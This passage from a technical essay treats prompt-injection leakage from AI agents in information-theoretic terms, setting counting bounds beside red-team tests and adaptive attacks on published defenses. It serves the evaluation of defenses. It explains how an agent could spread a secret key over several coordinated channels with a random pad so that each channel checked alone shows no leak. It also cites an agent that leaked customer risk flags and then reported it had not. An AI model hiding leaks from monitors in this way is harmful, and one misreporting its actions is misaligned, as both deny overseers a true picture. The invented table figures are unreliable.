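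Limiting an attacker's success rate to 1 percent is weak protection for a valuable secret. An attacker who succeeds 1 percent of the time and can send 100 separate emails has a 63 percent chance of getting the key. For a 128-bit key, 300 failed attacks are compatible with a min-entropy leakage of 121.4 bits, which is the leakage of the defense that fails one time in 100. An evaluator would need about 10³⁵ failed runs to show by testing alone that the leakage is at most 13 bits. The office agent's designer gets the same 13-bit limit by counting pages, replies and time slots.

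The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, but attacks on the same model often aren't. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. The attack success rate was 4.7 percent with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, the rates would have been about 38 percent with ten attempts and 99 percent with 100. The actual rates were lower, probably because some targets are much harder than others. An evaluator who repeats one attack on one target 300 times learns a lot about that target but little about the others.

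The limit covers only the kinds of attacks and tasks in the test. The agent that was safe in all 60 runs on Singapore's jobs was fully safe in only 33 of 55 runs on Korea's jobs in the same test system. Attackers can also adapt to a defense. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter cut the success rate of fixed attacks on DeepSeek-v4-Pro to 0.0 percent, but attacks developed against the defended agent succeeded 8.2 percent of the time.

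### What pass/fail tests do better

Pass/fail tests run the real system, so they can reveal leaks through channels that its designers didn't list as visible to outsiders. PromptArmor found the leak in Claude Cowork by attacking the product.

Pass/fail tests also work when nobody can list the possible secrets. In one of the institutes' tasks, an agent had to send an outside company a summary of a meeting. The notes included an internal remark that the agent's firm was considering suing that company. It's hard to list every sensitive remark that meeting notes might contain, let alone give each one a probability, but a reviewer can easily check whether the email included this one. In a sample of runs, human reviewers agreed with the model judge on 99.3 percent of criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6 percent in Korea's.

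In one case, the judge and the human reviewer disagreed about an agent that was supposed to summarize a list of software issues and leave out sensitive details, but read only the titles. The judge marked this as safe handling. The reviewer objected that the agent had never seen the sensitive data, so its ability to leave it out remained untested. Baek and colleagues therefore also report how often a safety criterion never came into play, which was up to 19.1 percent of the time. The same check is useful for estimates in bits, because an agent that never opens the file with the secret will appear to leak nothing.

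Many harms involve no disclosure. In one of Gong and colleagues' attacks, planted text gets a banking agent to schedule a payment of 51 instead of 50. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes attacks that made agents insert damaging admissions into legal filings, with success rates of up to 88.2 percent. An outsider may learn nothing from either attack, so the leak could be zero bits.

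A count of bits also doesn't show whether the agent is still useful, because an agent that refuses every task leaks nothing. The filter in *AutoDojo* reduced the share of ordinary tasks that DeepSeek-v4-Pro completed from 89.5 to 54.4 percent. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether agents that receive a phishing email about a real bill or account problem can ignore the fake link and deal with the problem on the genuine site. The agents did this without leaking anything in at most 27.7 percent of runs.

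Each failed run also leaves a record that a developer can use. In the refund job, one agent noted in its reasoning that it must not tell the customer about the internal risk flags on their account. It then listed the flags in a message to the customer and later reported that it hadn't revealed them. A developer who reads this can see that another reminder in the instructions probably won't help, and that a program should check outgoing messages for the flags. The developer couldn't learn this from an estimate of 0.3 bits per run.

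### Putting both kinds of evidence together

Successful attacks give a lower bound on the leak, and the counting bound gives an upper one. To compare the two, an evaluator can turn the cap into a limit on the success rate:

success rate ≤ 2^(cap in bits) × chance of a blind guess

Suppose the office agent held a random four-digit PIN and read only stored copies of web pages, which lowers the cap on what it can leak to 3 bits per task. No attack would then have more than an 8 in 10,000 chance of revealing the PIN in one task. Showing the same by testing would take about 3,750 runs in which every attack failed, and the result would hold only for the attacks tested.

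For the original office agent and its 128-bit key, the cap is 13 bits per task. Suppose the evaluators plant an email that tells the agent to send the first ten binary digits of the key through its choice of page, and a decoder gets all ten right in 240 of 300 runs. With 95 percent confidence, the true success rate is at least about 76 percent. A blind guess at ten digits succeeds one time in 1,024, so the min-entropy leakage is at least log₂(0.76 × 1,024), or 9.6 bits. The most an attacker can extract per task is therefore between 9.6 and 13 bits. A pass/fail test for the whole key would have recorded no successes in the same 300 runs.

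If the two limits are far apart, the evaluators know little about how much the agent can leak. With a free-text note, the office agent's cap is far larger than the key, so even if every attack failed, the leak could be anywhere from 0 to 128 bits. The evaluators could then look for better attacks or ask the designer to restrict the note. If the lower limit is above the upper one and chance can't explain it, the analysis contains an error. For example, an attack that reliably extracted 20 bits per task from the original office agent would prove that outsiders can see something missing from the list.

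AgentSecBench shows why a test result is more informative alongside evidence about the defense's design. For each attack, Alpay and Alpay record whether the defense removed the forbidden text before the model could read it. In a separate test, planted text told the models to print a marker, and the undefended models never did so in 16 runs. They had read the instruction but happened not to follow it, so another model or wording might give a different result. A defense that removed another customer's record also had zero failures in 16 runs, but in that case the model never received the record. If the secret appeared nowhere else, the leak is zero bits for any model and any wording.

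Privacy researchers already combine upper and lower bounds. Liu and colleagues explain that differential privacy gives an upper bound on how well anyone can tell whether a particular record was in a model's training data, and attacks that try to tell give a lower bound. But they also prove that neither bound limits how easily an attacker can extract the record's text, which is a different quantity. Evaluators of agents can also go wrong by mixing measures. The defense that leaks a key in 1 percent of runs has a mutual information of 1.28 bits and a min-entropy leakage of 121.4 bits. If one team reported the first figure as an upper bound and another the second as a lower bound, their results would seem to contradict each other, although both would be right.

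A report on the office agent that gave both kinds of evidence might contain the following entries. The test results are invented.

| Entry | Office agent |
|---|---|
| Secret | Random 128-bit key, new for each run |
| Defense | 1,024 approved pages, yes-or-no replies, four time slots |
| What an outsider can see | Page, reply and time slot, assumed to be the full list |
| Upper bound | 13 bits per task by maximal leakage, for any attacker |
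| Attack | Planted email that encodes ten digits as a choice of page |
| Same attack with the page list switched off | Decoder recovered the ten digits in 291 of 300 runs |
| Lower bound | 9.6 bits per task by min-entropy leakage, with 95% confidence |
| Whole key recovered in one task | 0 of 300 runs |
| Runs in which the agent never read the key | 6 of 300, counted as failed attacks |
| Other harm | Agent accepted an unwanted invitation in 11 runs |
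| Ordinary tasks completed | 88% with the defense, 93% without |
| Records | Full logs of all successful attacks |

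## What changes when the attacker adapts?

An adaptive attacker chooses each step based on the agent's earlier replies and the known defense. Evaluators usually write their test attacks in advance, but a real attacker can read the agent's first reply before writing a second email. Adapting this way can help the attacker a great deal, so an estimate of leakage based on fixed attacks may be far too low.

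### Ten questions or 1,023

Suppose a firm is about to bid for a contract, and the bid is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 1,024. An attacker can choose an amount and learn only whether the bid is above it. A program can leak this kind of information by accident. *Synthesis of Adaptive Side-Channel Attacks* (Phan, Bang and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program that compares a secret number with one supplied by the user. The program always returns the same result, but it pauses for one second if the secret is no larger than the user's number and for two seconds if it is larger.

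An adaptive attacker first asks whether the bid is above 512. Either answer leaves 512 amounts, and the next question halves them again. After ten questions only one amount is left, so the leak is 10 bits.

An attacker who has to write all the questions in advance needs 1,023 of them to be sure of finding the exact bid. Each of the 1,023 pairs of neighboring amounts needs its own question. For example, only "is it above 512?" can separate 512 from 513, because every other question gets the same answer for both. Ten fixed questions divide the range into 11 intervals, and the answers reveal only which interval contains the bid. The leak is therefore at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, and the attacker has about a 1 percent chance of naming the exact amount.

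An evaluator who tried only fixed lists of ten questions would underestimate the leak by 6.5 bits. Ten yes-or-no answers have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so the counting bound is 10 bits, which is the right limit for the adaptive attacker. A fixed list leaks less because most of those combinations can't occur. For example, a bid can't be above 700 without also being above 300.

Adapting helps this much only because the attacker's choice of questions is limited. If the agent obeyed any instruction, the attacker could number the amounts in binary and ask for each digit, using ten questions fixed in advance. A misaligned agent already knows the secret, so it doesn't need to ask anything. Adapting is most useful to an outsider who doesn't know where the secret is, which wording the model will obey, or how the defense will react.

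The attacker also has to see each answer before asking the next question. If the firm sent out its replies only once a day, the ten-question attack would take ten days. The attacker could instead finish in two days by asking 31 questions each day. The first day's answers would narrow the bid down to a block of 32 amounts, and the second day's would identify it. Delaying replies therefore slows an adaptive attacker down or forces them to ask more questions, but it doesn't keep the secret safe.

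### Attacks as decision trees

*An Information-Theoretic Model for Adaptive Side-Channel Attacks* (Köpf and Basin, 2007) studies side-channel attacks, which recover a cryptographic key from clues such as how long a device takes to respond. It describes an adaptive attack as a tree. Each message the attacker can send divides the possible keys into groups, and the response reveals which group contains the real key. The attacker then chooses the next message based on that group.

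In one small example, the key is 1, 2, 3 or 4. The attacker can test whether the key is 1, whether it is 4, or whether it is one of 1 and 2. An adaptive attacker starts with the last test. If the key is 1 or 2, the attacker next tests whether it is 1, and otherwise whether it is 4. This always identifies the key in two tests. If the attacker has to choose the two tests in advance, two of the four keys remain indistinguishable, which leaves an average uncertainty of half a bit.

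Köpf and Basin calculate how much uncertainty remains after n steps of the best possible attack, assuming the attacker knows exactly how the system works and has unlimited computing power. In the four-key example, the uncertainty falls from 2 bits to 1 and then to 0. These step-by-step figures are more useful to a designer than a single total because they show how many interactions the system can safely allow.

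*Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* (Boreale and Pampaloni, 2015) extends the model to noisy systems and to any prior. Each attacker action has its own channel table, and a strategy is a rule that picks the next action from the observations so far. The leak is the average drop in the attacker's uncertainty by the end of the attack, where uncertainty can be Shannon entropy, the chance of a wrong guess or one of several other measures.

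Boreale and Pampaloni illustrate the model with a hospital's table of ten unnamed patients. An attacker wants to know which row describes John Doe, and can ask for two of three facts about him: his ZIP code, his age and the date he left the hospital. Identifying the row for certain would take log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. In one adaptive strategy, which they don't present as the best, the attacker asks for the ZIP code, then chooses between the other two questions, and gains 2.45 bits. Always asking for the ZIP code and the age would gain 2.92 bits, so a good fixed list can beat a poor adaptive strategy. No attacker can gain more than 2.92 bits, because two pairs of patients have identical entries for all three facts.

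The best strategy can be found by backward induction, which means starting from the last question. Let Vₙ(p) be the most that an attacker with beliefs p can learn, on average, from n questions. Then

Vₙ(p) = maxₐ [ Iₐ(p) + Σᵧ pₐ(y) Vₙ₋₁(pₐᵧ) ]

Here Iₐ(p) is how much question a reveals immediately, pₐ(y) is the probability of answer y, and pₐᵧ is the attacker's belief distribution after that answer. With one question left, the attacker picks the most revealing one. With two left, the attacker also considers how much the last question will reveal after each possible answer. In a version of the hospital example with random errors in the ages, this method finds a two-question strategy that gains about 2.4 bits, compared with 2.31 for the illustrative strategy.

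Backward induction quickly becomes impractical. A simple version may have to consider up to (actions × observations)ⁿ⁺¹ situations, which is about 10³⁶ for ten questions about the bid. Boreale and Pampaloni also prove that for systems with a compact description, such as a logical formula, it is NP-hard to decide whether even a single question can leak anything, so no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time. An agent that reads mail will accept any email a person could write, so evaluators can't expect to calculate the best attack on it.

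Boreale and Pampaloni prove a limit on the advantage of adapting. Suppose an adaptive strategy uses at most n questions along any path and h different questions in the whole tree. A fixed list that repeats each of the h questions n times leaks at least as much, because it contains all the questions on any path the adaptive attacker could take. The list is longer than the adaptive strategy by a factor of at most the number of available actions. If the answers contain no noise, asking each question once is enough. The tree for the bid contains 1,023 different questions, and a fixed list needs all of them.

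With no limit on the number of actions, an adaptive attacker and one who follows a fixed list end up with the same information. Two secrets are indistinguishable if, for every action, each observation is equally likely under both. Any attacker can learn at most which group of indistinguishable secrets contains the real one, and a fixed list that repeats every action often enough will also identify that group.

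For an evaluator, the number of available actions matters most. Testing fixed lists of questions may be enough if the attacker has only three possible questions, but if there are thousands, a short fixed list can miss almost the whole leak. Boreale and Pampaloni describe a row of envelopes in which one holds a secret bit and every other holds the number of the envelope with the bit. An adaptive attacker opens any envelope, reads the number and opens the right one. With 1,000 envelopes, an attacker who picks two in advance finds the bit only twice in 1,000 attempts on average, so the average leak is 0.002 bits instead of 1. Similarly, an agent may reveal a list of file names that contains nothing secret but that the attacker can use to work out which file to ask for next.

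### Agents with memory

Boreale and Pampaloni assume that the system is stateless, meaning each answer depends only on the secret and the current question. This describes an AI agent poorly, because an agent usually remembers the conversation and may keep notes or change the files it works with. The order of the questions then matters, so a fixed list may get different answers even if it includes all the right questions.

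Suppose an agent answers only ten messages from any sender. An adaptive attacker can still learn the whole bid, while an attacker with a fixed list of questions can learn at most 3.5 bits. A longer list won't help because the agent ignores everything after the tenth question. Under this cap, the limit on the advantage of adapting no longer holds, and the two attackers no longer end up learning the same amount.

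Memory can also help the defense. An agent that remembers a suspicious request might refuse all later requests, which would stop an attacker who has to try several wordings. But an attacker may need the agent's memory to keep track of a leak that takes several tasks.

The model also assumes that the defender doesn't react to what the attacker does, so Boreale and Pampaloni consider only strategies without random choices. If a firm blocks a sender or tightens a filter after an alarm, an attacker might benefit from being unpredictable.

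Mardziel and colleagues (2014) study systems with memory, in which the secret can change over time and successive answers need not be independent. Like Boreale and Pampaloni, they use backward induction. In principle, an evaluator could apply this method to an agent by including the agent's memory in the description of the system. But the memory may be many pages long, and there are far too many possible texts for the calculation.

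### Bits per query in tests on language models

Since nobody can calculate the best attack on a language model, researchers compare attacks by trying them. *Bits Leaked per Query* compares attacks on GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. The attacks were meant to extract a model's hidden instructions, get it to produce harmful text, or recover articles that the experimenters had tried to make it forget.

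The experiments also varied how much the attacker could see. At the lowest level, the attacker saw only the model's answer. The other levels added the model's written reasoning, the probabilities behind its choice of words, or both.

The fixed attack paraphrased prepared requests until one worked. One adaptive attack adjusted a string of tokens at the end of the request, keeping the changes that made the model more likely to comply. Another passed each refusal to a second language model, which rewrote the request. All attacks stopped after 2,000 queries.

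The inverse relation between queries needed and bits leaked per query held only for the adaptive attacks. On a log-log plot, an exact inverse proportion has a slope of −1, and the slopes for the adaptive attacks were between −0.97 and −1.03. The slopes for the fixed attack were between −0.32 and 0.26, so leaking more bits per query helped it little or not at all. Seeing word probabilities cut the number of queries that adaptive attackers needed from about 1,000 to about 100, and seeing written reasoning cut it to a few dozen.

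*How many queries does it take to break an AI?*, an article from MBZUAI, the university where the research took place, calls this contrast "a nice sanity check" that attackers have to use the leaked information to benefit from it. But the experiment's design partly produced the contrast, because the fixed attack never used the word probabilities and so couldn't have benefited from their disclosure. The limit of 2,000 queries may also have flattened the slopes.

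The bits in these experiments measure how much a reply reveals about whether the attack succeeds, which can't be more than 1 bit because there are only two outcomes. They don't measure stolen data, so a reply that contains 1,000 words of hidden instructions may give away thousands of bits of text but still counts as at most 1 bit. A refusal that mentions a planned merger may count as a failed attack even though it gives the secret away.

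The inverse relation may also follow in part from the definitions. *Bits Leaked per Query* defines success as something that can be determined from the model's reply. If the attacker sees the whole reply, the mutual information between the reply and success depends only on the success rate. An attack that works in 1 percent of independent tries leaks 0.08 bits per query by this measure and needs 100 tries on average, while one that works in 10 percent leaks 0.47 bits and needs ten. Attacks that leak more bits per query would therefore need fewer queries even if the attackers learned nothing from earlier replies.

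The estimates come from neural networks and, apart from sampling error, are lower bounds on mutual information, so the true leak may be larger. A firm that uses an estimate to decide how many queries are safe could therefore allow too many. If the estimate is 0.1 bits per query and the true value is 0.2, an attacker may need only half as many queries as the firm expects.

### A theorem that fails for small secrets

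According to a theorem in *Bits Leaked per Query*, an attacker needs at least log₂(1/ε) ÷ I queries for any kind of secret, even if the attacker adapts. As before, ε is the accepted error rate, but I is now the largest mutual information between the secret and the reply to any single query.

Dividing log₂(1/error rate) by the number of bits leaked per query can overestimate how many queries an attacker needs. Suppose a secret is equally likely to be yes or no, and the agent reveals it in one reply. That reply leaks 1 bit, and the attacker learns the secret with certainty after one query. But the formula gives log₂ 1,024 ÷ 1 = 10 queries for an error rate of 1 in 1,024, and infinitely many for an error rate of zero.

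The mistake is in the last steps of the proof. The proof starts from Fano's inequality, by which the total information gained must be at least the initial uncertainty about the secret minus the uncertainty that can remain at an error rate of ε. It then bounds the remaining uncertainty below log₂(1/ε), which would mean that the attacker needs more than the initial uncertainty minus log₂(1/ε). The proof instead drops the initial uncertainty and ends with the claim that the attacker needs at least log₂(1/ε).

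Fano's inequality does support a different bound, which the paper derives for a secret with K equally likely values:

N ≥ [ (1 − ε) log₂ K − 1 ] ÷ I

For the office agent's 128-bit key, with at most 13 bits leaked per task and an error rate of 1 in 1,024, the corrected bound gives 126.9 ÷ 13, or ten tasks after rounding up. This matches the ten tasks counted for learning the key with certainty. The theorem's formula gives only one task. It is true for large secrets like this one, but much too weak to be useful. At this error rate, the formula follows from the corrected bound only if the secret has more than about 11 bits.

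The corrected bound is never above zero for a yes-or-no secret, so it isn't useful there. When both values are equally likely, a sharper form of Fano's inequality gives N ≥ (1 − h(ε)) ÷ I, where h(ε) is the entropy of an event with probability ε. In the example, the bound is 0.99 ÷ 1, so the attacker needs at least one query.

### When later queries leak more

Another problem with the proof is that it calculates I from the attacker's beliefs before the first query and assumes that no later query can reveal more on average. An adaptive attacker can use early replies to find a much more revealing question.

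Suppose a ten-digit binary code is in one of four folders. The secret is the code and its location, 12 bits in total. The attacker can ask two yes-or-no questions that together identify the folder, and can request the code from any folder. The right folder returns the code, and a wrong one returns ten fresh random digits. Before the attacker knows the location, a request has a one in four chance of returning the real code, so its mutual information with the secret is 2.5 bits. No other question reveals more than 1 bit at that point, so I = 2.5. An adaptive attacker who asks the two questions and then requests the code leaks all 12 bits in three queries, which is more than the 7.5 bits obtained by multiplying I by three.

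The corrected bound also fails here if I is 2.5 bits, because it then gives five queries for a very small error rate, while the attack takes only three. To cover adaptive attackers, I has to be a cap on how much each reply can leak, whatever the attacker already knows. The counting bound gives a cap of 10 bits, because each reply contains at most ten binary digits. With I set to 10 bits, the corrected bound gives two queries, which is consistent with the attack's three.

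The NeurIPS 2025 version of *Bits Leaked per Query* adds a condition to the bound for K values. Given the secret, the replies must be independent and follow the same probability distribution. This describes an attacker who keeps sending the same query, so the bound doesn't cover adaptive attacks.

### How quickly an attacker can become sure

*Bits Leaked per Query* also argues that an attacker can nearly reach the claimed minimum with a sequential test. The attacker keeps asking, adds up the evidence for each value of a yes-or-no secret, and stops once the evidence is strong enough. The attacker is adapting even if the question never changes, because the replies determine when it stops.

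The average evidence per reply is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how different two sets of probabilities are. If p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of each reply under the two values of the secret, it is

D = Σᵧ p₁(y) log₂ [ p₁(y) ÷ p₀(y) ]

For the agent whose answers to meeting requests depend on a planned merger, D is 0.9 log₂ 9 − 0.1 log₂ 9, or about 2.5 bits, and swapping p₁ and p₀ gives the same value. The paper's main text equates mutual information with the average of these two divergences, which would mean that a reply reveals 2.5 bits about a one-bit secret. The true mutual information is 0.53 bits. The appendix makes a similar mistake when it uses the symbol for mutual information to denote the KL divergence itself.

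When both values of the secret are equally likely, the mutual information is at most half of D. So for small error rates, a sequential test needs, on average, at most about half the theorem's minimum number of queries. In the example of the meeting replies, suppose the attacker starts with even odds, wants an error rate of at most 1 in 1,024, and gets an independent reply to each request.

| Method or formula | Replies |
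|---|---|
| Minimum according to the theorem | 19 |
| Fixed number of replies, then go with the majority | 9 |
| Stop when one answer leads by four | 5 on average |
| Minimum according to Fano's inequality | 2 |

Both real attacks need fewer replies than the supposed minimum. An attacker who fixes the number of replies in advance needs nine, and an adaptive attacker who stops early needs just over half as many. The bound from Fano's inequality is correct but loose. The theorem's formula is right that the number of replies needed to learn a noisy yes-or-no secret grows with log(1/ε), but the rate is determined by the KL divergence, not the mutual information.

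The NeurIPS version of *Bits Leaked per Query* keeps the theorem and its proof, including the incorrect step about KL divergence, and the abstract on the conference's page still states the bound. The measured inverse relation doesn't depend on the proof. But a firm shouldn't use the formula to set a query limit. If the formula gives ten queries as the minimum needed to learn a yes-or-no secret, the firm might allow nine, when one could be enough to reveal it.

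### Defenses that broke under adaptive attacks

Testing a defense only against fixed attacks can make it look much stronger than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tuned attacks to each of 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The developers of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

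Nasr and colleagues searched for attacks in several ways, including computer programs that improved their attempts over many rounds and a contest with more than 500 human participants. None of these methods required a fundamentally new kind of attack. They shared a basic structure in which the attacker tried some candidate attacks, scored the results and used the best ones to produce the next candidates.

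Two of the defenses tried to keep the model focused on the user's request, one by marking parts of the text with special symbols and the other by repeating the request after the untrusted text. On AgentDojo's simulated office and banking tasks, the benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, but an automated search raised the rate above 95 percent for both defenses. Contest participants also found 265 successful attacks on one defense and 178 on the other. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with and without these defenses.

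Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken at all, not how much computing that would take. In their view, a defense that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours isn't secure. A stranger who can send an agent only a few emails and sees no replies couldn't search for a working attack this way on the agent itself. But if anyone can buy the agent, the stranger could develop the attack on another copy and email only the finished version to the target.

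The effect of adapting varies a lot. In the newer *AutoDojo* tests, attacks tuned against the filter succeeded 8.2 percent of the time, far less often than most of the attacks Nasr and colleagues developed. Evaluators therefore can't correct a result from fixed attacks by multiplying it by a standard factor. The comparison doesn't show that newer defenses are stronger, because the two studies used different models, defenses and search methods.

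### Which limits still hold

The counting bound holds for adaptive attackers. If each reply can take one of M forms, n questions can produce at most Mⁿ sequences of replies, however the attacker chooses the questions, so the leak is at most n log₂ M bits. The questions add nothing to the count because the attacker already knows them. The agent's memory doesn't change the bound, since the count includes every reply the agent could give. The office agent can therefore leak at most 13 bits per task and 130 bits in ten tasks. Maximal leakage has its own rule for adding up the leak over the steps of an adaptive attack.

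A guarantee of zero flow also holds if it covers every action the attacker can take, because changing the questions then reveals nothing.

An adaptive attacker may still get around the assumptions behind these limits, for example by looking for an observation that the designer left off the list or by sending more emails to start more tasks.

Results from fixed attacks are still valid lower bounds, but they don't limit what somebody could extract by tuning an attack to the defense.

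Evaluators can get a higher lower bound on the leak by letting their attackers adapt during the test. They then have to measure the final attack on fresh runs with new secrets. Suppose an agent leaks nothing about a yes-or-no secret, and the evaluators try 1,000 attacks 20 times each. The best attack will probably guess right at least 17 times out of 20 by luck. Only new runs would show that it does no better than a coin flip.

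A report on such a test should also state how many queries the attackers could make, which replies they saw and what they knew about the defense. A low success rate means little if the attackers had one try and no feedback, but it is much stronger evidence if experts with full knowledge of the defense spent weeks trying to break it.

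## What happens when several channels are open at once?

The office agent can leak its key through its choice of page, its calendar reply and the time slot in which it acts. The total leak may be much larger than the sum of the leaks an evaluator measures on each channel separately. It may also be smaller, if several channels reveal the same information.

### Two channels that leak nothing alone

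Suppose an agent draws 128 random binary digits, called a pad, and sends them through one channel. It sends an altered copy of the key through a second channel, flipping each digit of the key where the pad has a 1 and leaving the rest unchanged.

Suppose one channel reveals a random pad of 128 binary digits, and a second reveals a 128-digit key with each digit flipped wherever the pad has a 1. The pad is independent of the key, so the first channel leaks 0 bits. The disguised key is equally likely to be any 128-digit string, whatever the real key is, so the second channel also leaks 0 bits. But anyone who sees both strings can undo the flips and read the key, so together the channels leak all 128 bits. Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi use a one-digit version of this example as a counterexample in *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow*. Switching to another common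 measure of leakage doesn't avoid the problem, because they all give zero for an observation that is independent of the secret.

The office agent could use the same trick. It fetches a page at random, which gives it ten random digits, and uses three of them as a pad for three digits of the key. It then sends one disguised digit through the calendar reply and two through the time slot. An evaluator who tested the page, the reply and the slot separately would find no leak in any of them. Someone who saw all three would learn three digits of the key per task, and the whole key after 43 tasks.

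Testing channels in pairs isn't enough either. The agent could mask one digit of the key with two random digits, send one random digit through the page and the other through the slot, and put the masked digit in the reply. Any two of these channels would leak nothing, but all three together would reveal the digit.

### When separate leaks can be added

The pad works because the second channel's output depends on the first channel's output as well as on the key. Two channels are independent if, for any given secret, the output of one has no effect on the output of the other. The combined mutual information of independent channels is never more than the sum of their separate values, but their combined min-entropy leakage under a fixed prior can exceed the sum.

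Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a firm is planning a merger. An attacker can observe two independent signals, each right 80 percent of the time. Without either signal, the attacker guesses "no merger" and is right 90 percent of the time.

The probability that there is a merger and a single signal points to it is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The probability of a false alarm is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so "no merger" is still the better guess when the signal points to a merger. A single signal therefore never changes the guess, and its min-entropy leakage is zero.

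The probability that there is a merger and both signals point to it is 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.064. The probability that there is no merger but both signals point to one is 0.9 × 0.2² = 0.036. "Merger" is therefore the better guess when both signals point to it, and guessing it raises the attacker's overall chance of being right by the difference, 0.028, from 0.90 to 0.928. Together the signals leak log₂(0.928 ÷ 0.90), or 0.044 bits, although each leaks zero bits on its own. Measured by mutual information, each signal leaks about 0.10 bits, and the two together leak no more than 0.21.

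Kawamoto and colleagues prove a limit for independent channels that share a secret:

combined leakage ≤ leakage 1 + leakage 2 + log₂(p_max ÷ p_min)

Here p_max and p_min are the prior probabilities of the most and least likely values of the secret. The limit is of little use when the prior is far from even. In the merger example, the last term is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, which makes the limit useless for a secret with only two values. For a random key, the last term is zero, so the combined leakage is at most the sum of the two separate leaks. The combined leakage is also at least as large as the larger of the two.

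Channels may also carry separate secrets, such as a PIN and a merger plan. If the secrets are unrelated and the channels independent, the min-entropy leakages add up exactly. If the secrets are related, the sum may be too high or too low. Kawamoto and colleagues show that the error is at most log₂(r_max ÷ r_min), where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest values of p(x₁)p(x₂) ÷ p(x₁,x₂) across all pairs of possible secrets. This bound requires that every such pair can occur.

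For example, two yes-or-no facts might each have even odds and agree 80 percent of the time. Then r is 0.25 ÷ 0.4 = 0.625 when they agree and 0.25 ÷ 0.1 = 2.5 when they don't, so the sum could be off by as much as 2 bits. The two facts contain at most 2 bits in total, so an evaluator would do better to treat them as a single secret with four values.

### A rule for coordinated channels

Maximal leakage has a rule that covers both independent and coordinated channels. In *A New Approach to Adaptive Data Analysis and Learning via Maximal Leakage*, Esposito, Gastpar and Issa (2019) studied analysts who choose each statistical test after seeing earlier results. The same mathematics applies to an attacker who chooses each question after seeing earlier answers.

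Suppose the first observation, y, has a maximal leakage of at most k₁ bits. Suppose also that, for every value y can take, the second observation, z, leaks at most k₂ bits to someone who already knows y. Then the two together leak at most k₁ + k₂ bits.

The proof takes only a few lines. The maximal leakage of the pair is the logarithm of

Σᵧ Σ_z maxₓ p(y|x) p(z|x,y)

The maximum of a product is never more than the product of the separate maxima, so this sum is at most

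Σᵧ [ maxₓ p(y|x) × Σ_z maxₓ p(z|x,y) ]

By assumption, the inner sum over z is at most 2^k₂ for every y. Moving this bound outside the brackets leaves the sum of maxₓ p(y|x) over all y, which is at most 2^k₁. The whole expression is therefore at most 2^k₁ × 2^k₂, and its logarithm is at most k₁ + k₂. Repeating the argument extends the rule to any number of observations.

The pad example shows why the rule includes the words "for every value y can take". The disguised key leaks 0 bits to someone who hasn't seen the pad but 128 bits to someone who has, so the correct k₂ is 128 and the rule gives 0 + 128 = 128 bits. An evaluator who measured the disguised key alone would set k₂ to 0 and wrongly get a total of 0 bits.

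The rule works for maximal leakage because the attacker's beliefs affect it only by ruling some secrets out. Learning y may change those beliefs completely, but k₂ remains a valid limit. Mutual information also depends on how likely the attacker thinks each secret is, which is why the attacker who first located the right folder could then learn more from one request than from any opening question.

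The office agent's limit of 13 bits per task satisfies the condition. The reply has two possible values, so it can leak at most 1 bit, whichever page the attacker has already seen. Likewise, the page can leak at most 10 bits and the time slot at most 2, whatever happens on the other channels. However the agent coordinates the channels, including by using one as a pad for another, each task still ends in one of 8,192 combinations. The trick that sent three disguised digits per task used less than a quarter of the limit because it left most of the page choice unused. An agent that splits its leak this way leaks more slowly in order to avoid detection.

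Each limit must cover everything the agent can do on that channel. If the agent had to give a written reason whenever it declined an invitation, the limit for the reply would have to allow for the longest reason it could write, even if it accepted most invitations.

When channels form a chain instead, the whole chain leaks at most as much as the link that leaks least. Esposito and colleagues list this as a basic property of maximal leakage. Suppose one agent reads the key and sends a message to a second agent, which writes to an outsider and has no other access to the key. The outsider can't learn more about the key than the first agent's message contains. If a firm restricts that message to yes or no, each message leaks at most 1 bit of the key, even if the second agent can write pages of text.

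This protects only secrets that enter the chain before the narrow link. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studies chains in which every agent has private data. An agent's output can depend on that data without stating it, and later agents may pass on the information it carries. The paper therefore uses mutual information to measure the leak across the whole chain instead of checking each agent for explicit disclosures.

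### Repeated observations of one secret

Adding up the leaks from independent observations gives a valid upper limit when all secrets are equally likely, but the sum can far exceed the true leak. *Strong Asymptotic Composition Theorems for Sibson Mutual Information* (Wu, Issa and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who repeatedly observes the same secret, each time with fresh noise. The sum of the separate leaks grows without limit, while the true mutual information levels off at the secret's entropy and the true maximal leakage levels off at the logarithm of the number of possible secrets. Both results assume that every secret produces a different pattern of observations, because repetition cannot distinguish secrets that produce the same pattern.

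One example is the agent that declines 90 percent of meeting requests when a merger is coming and 10 percent when none is. The table assumes even odds of a merger and independent replies.

| Replies | Mutual information | Sum of separate values | Maximal leakage | Sum of separate values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits | 0.85 bits | 0.85 bits |
| 2 | 0.74 bits | 1.06 bits | 0.85 bits | 1.70 bits |
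| 3 | 0.86 bits | 1.59 bits | 0.96 bits | 2.54 bits |
| 5 | 0.96 bits | 2.66 bits | 0.99 bits | 4.24 bits |
| 10 | 0.997 bits | 5.31 bits | 0.999 bits | 8.48 bits |

The second reply adds nothing to the maximal leakage. If it agrees with the first, the attacker's guess stays the same, and if it disagrees, the attacker is back to even odds. Overall, the chance of guessing right is 90 percent with one reply or with both. The second reply still makes the attacker surer when the two agree, which increases the mutual information.

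Wu and colleagues also show how fast the leak approaches its limit. The speed depends on the Chernoff information, which measures how easily an observer can tell two sets of probabilities apart:

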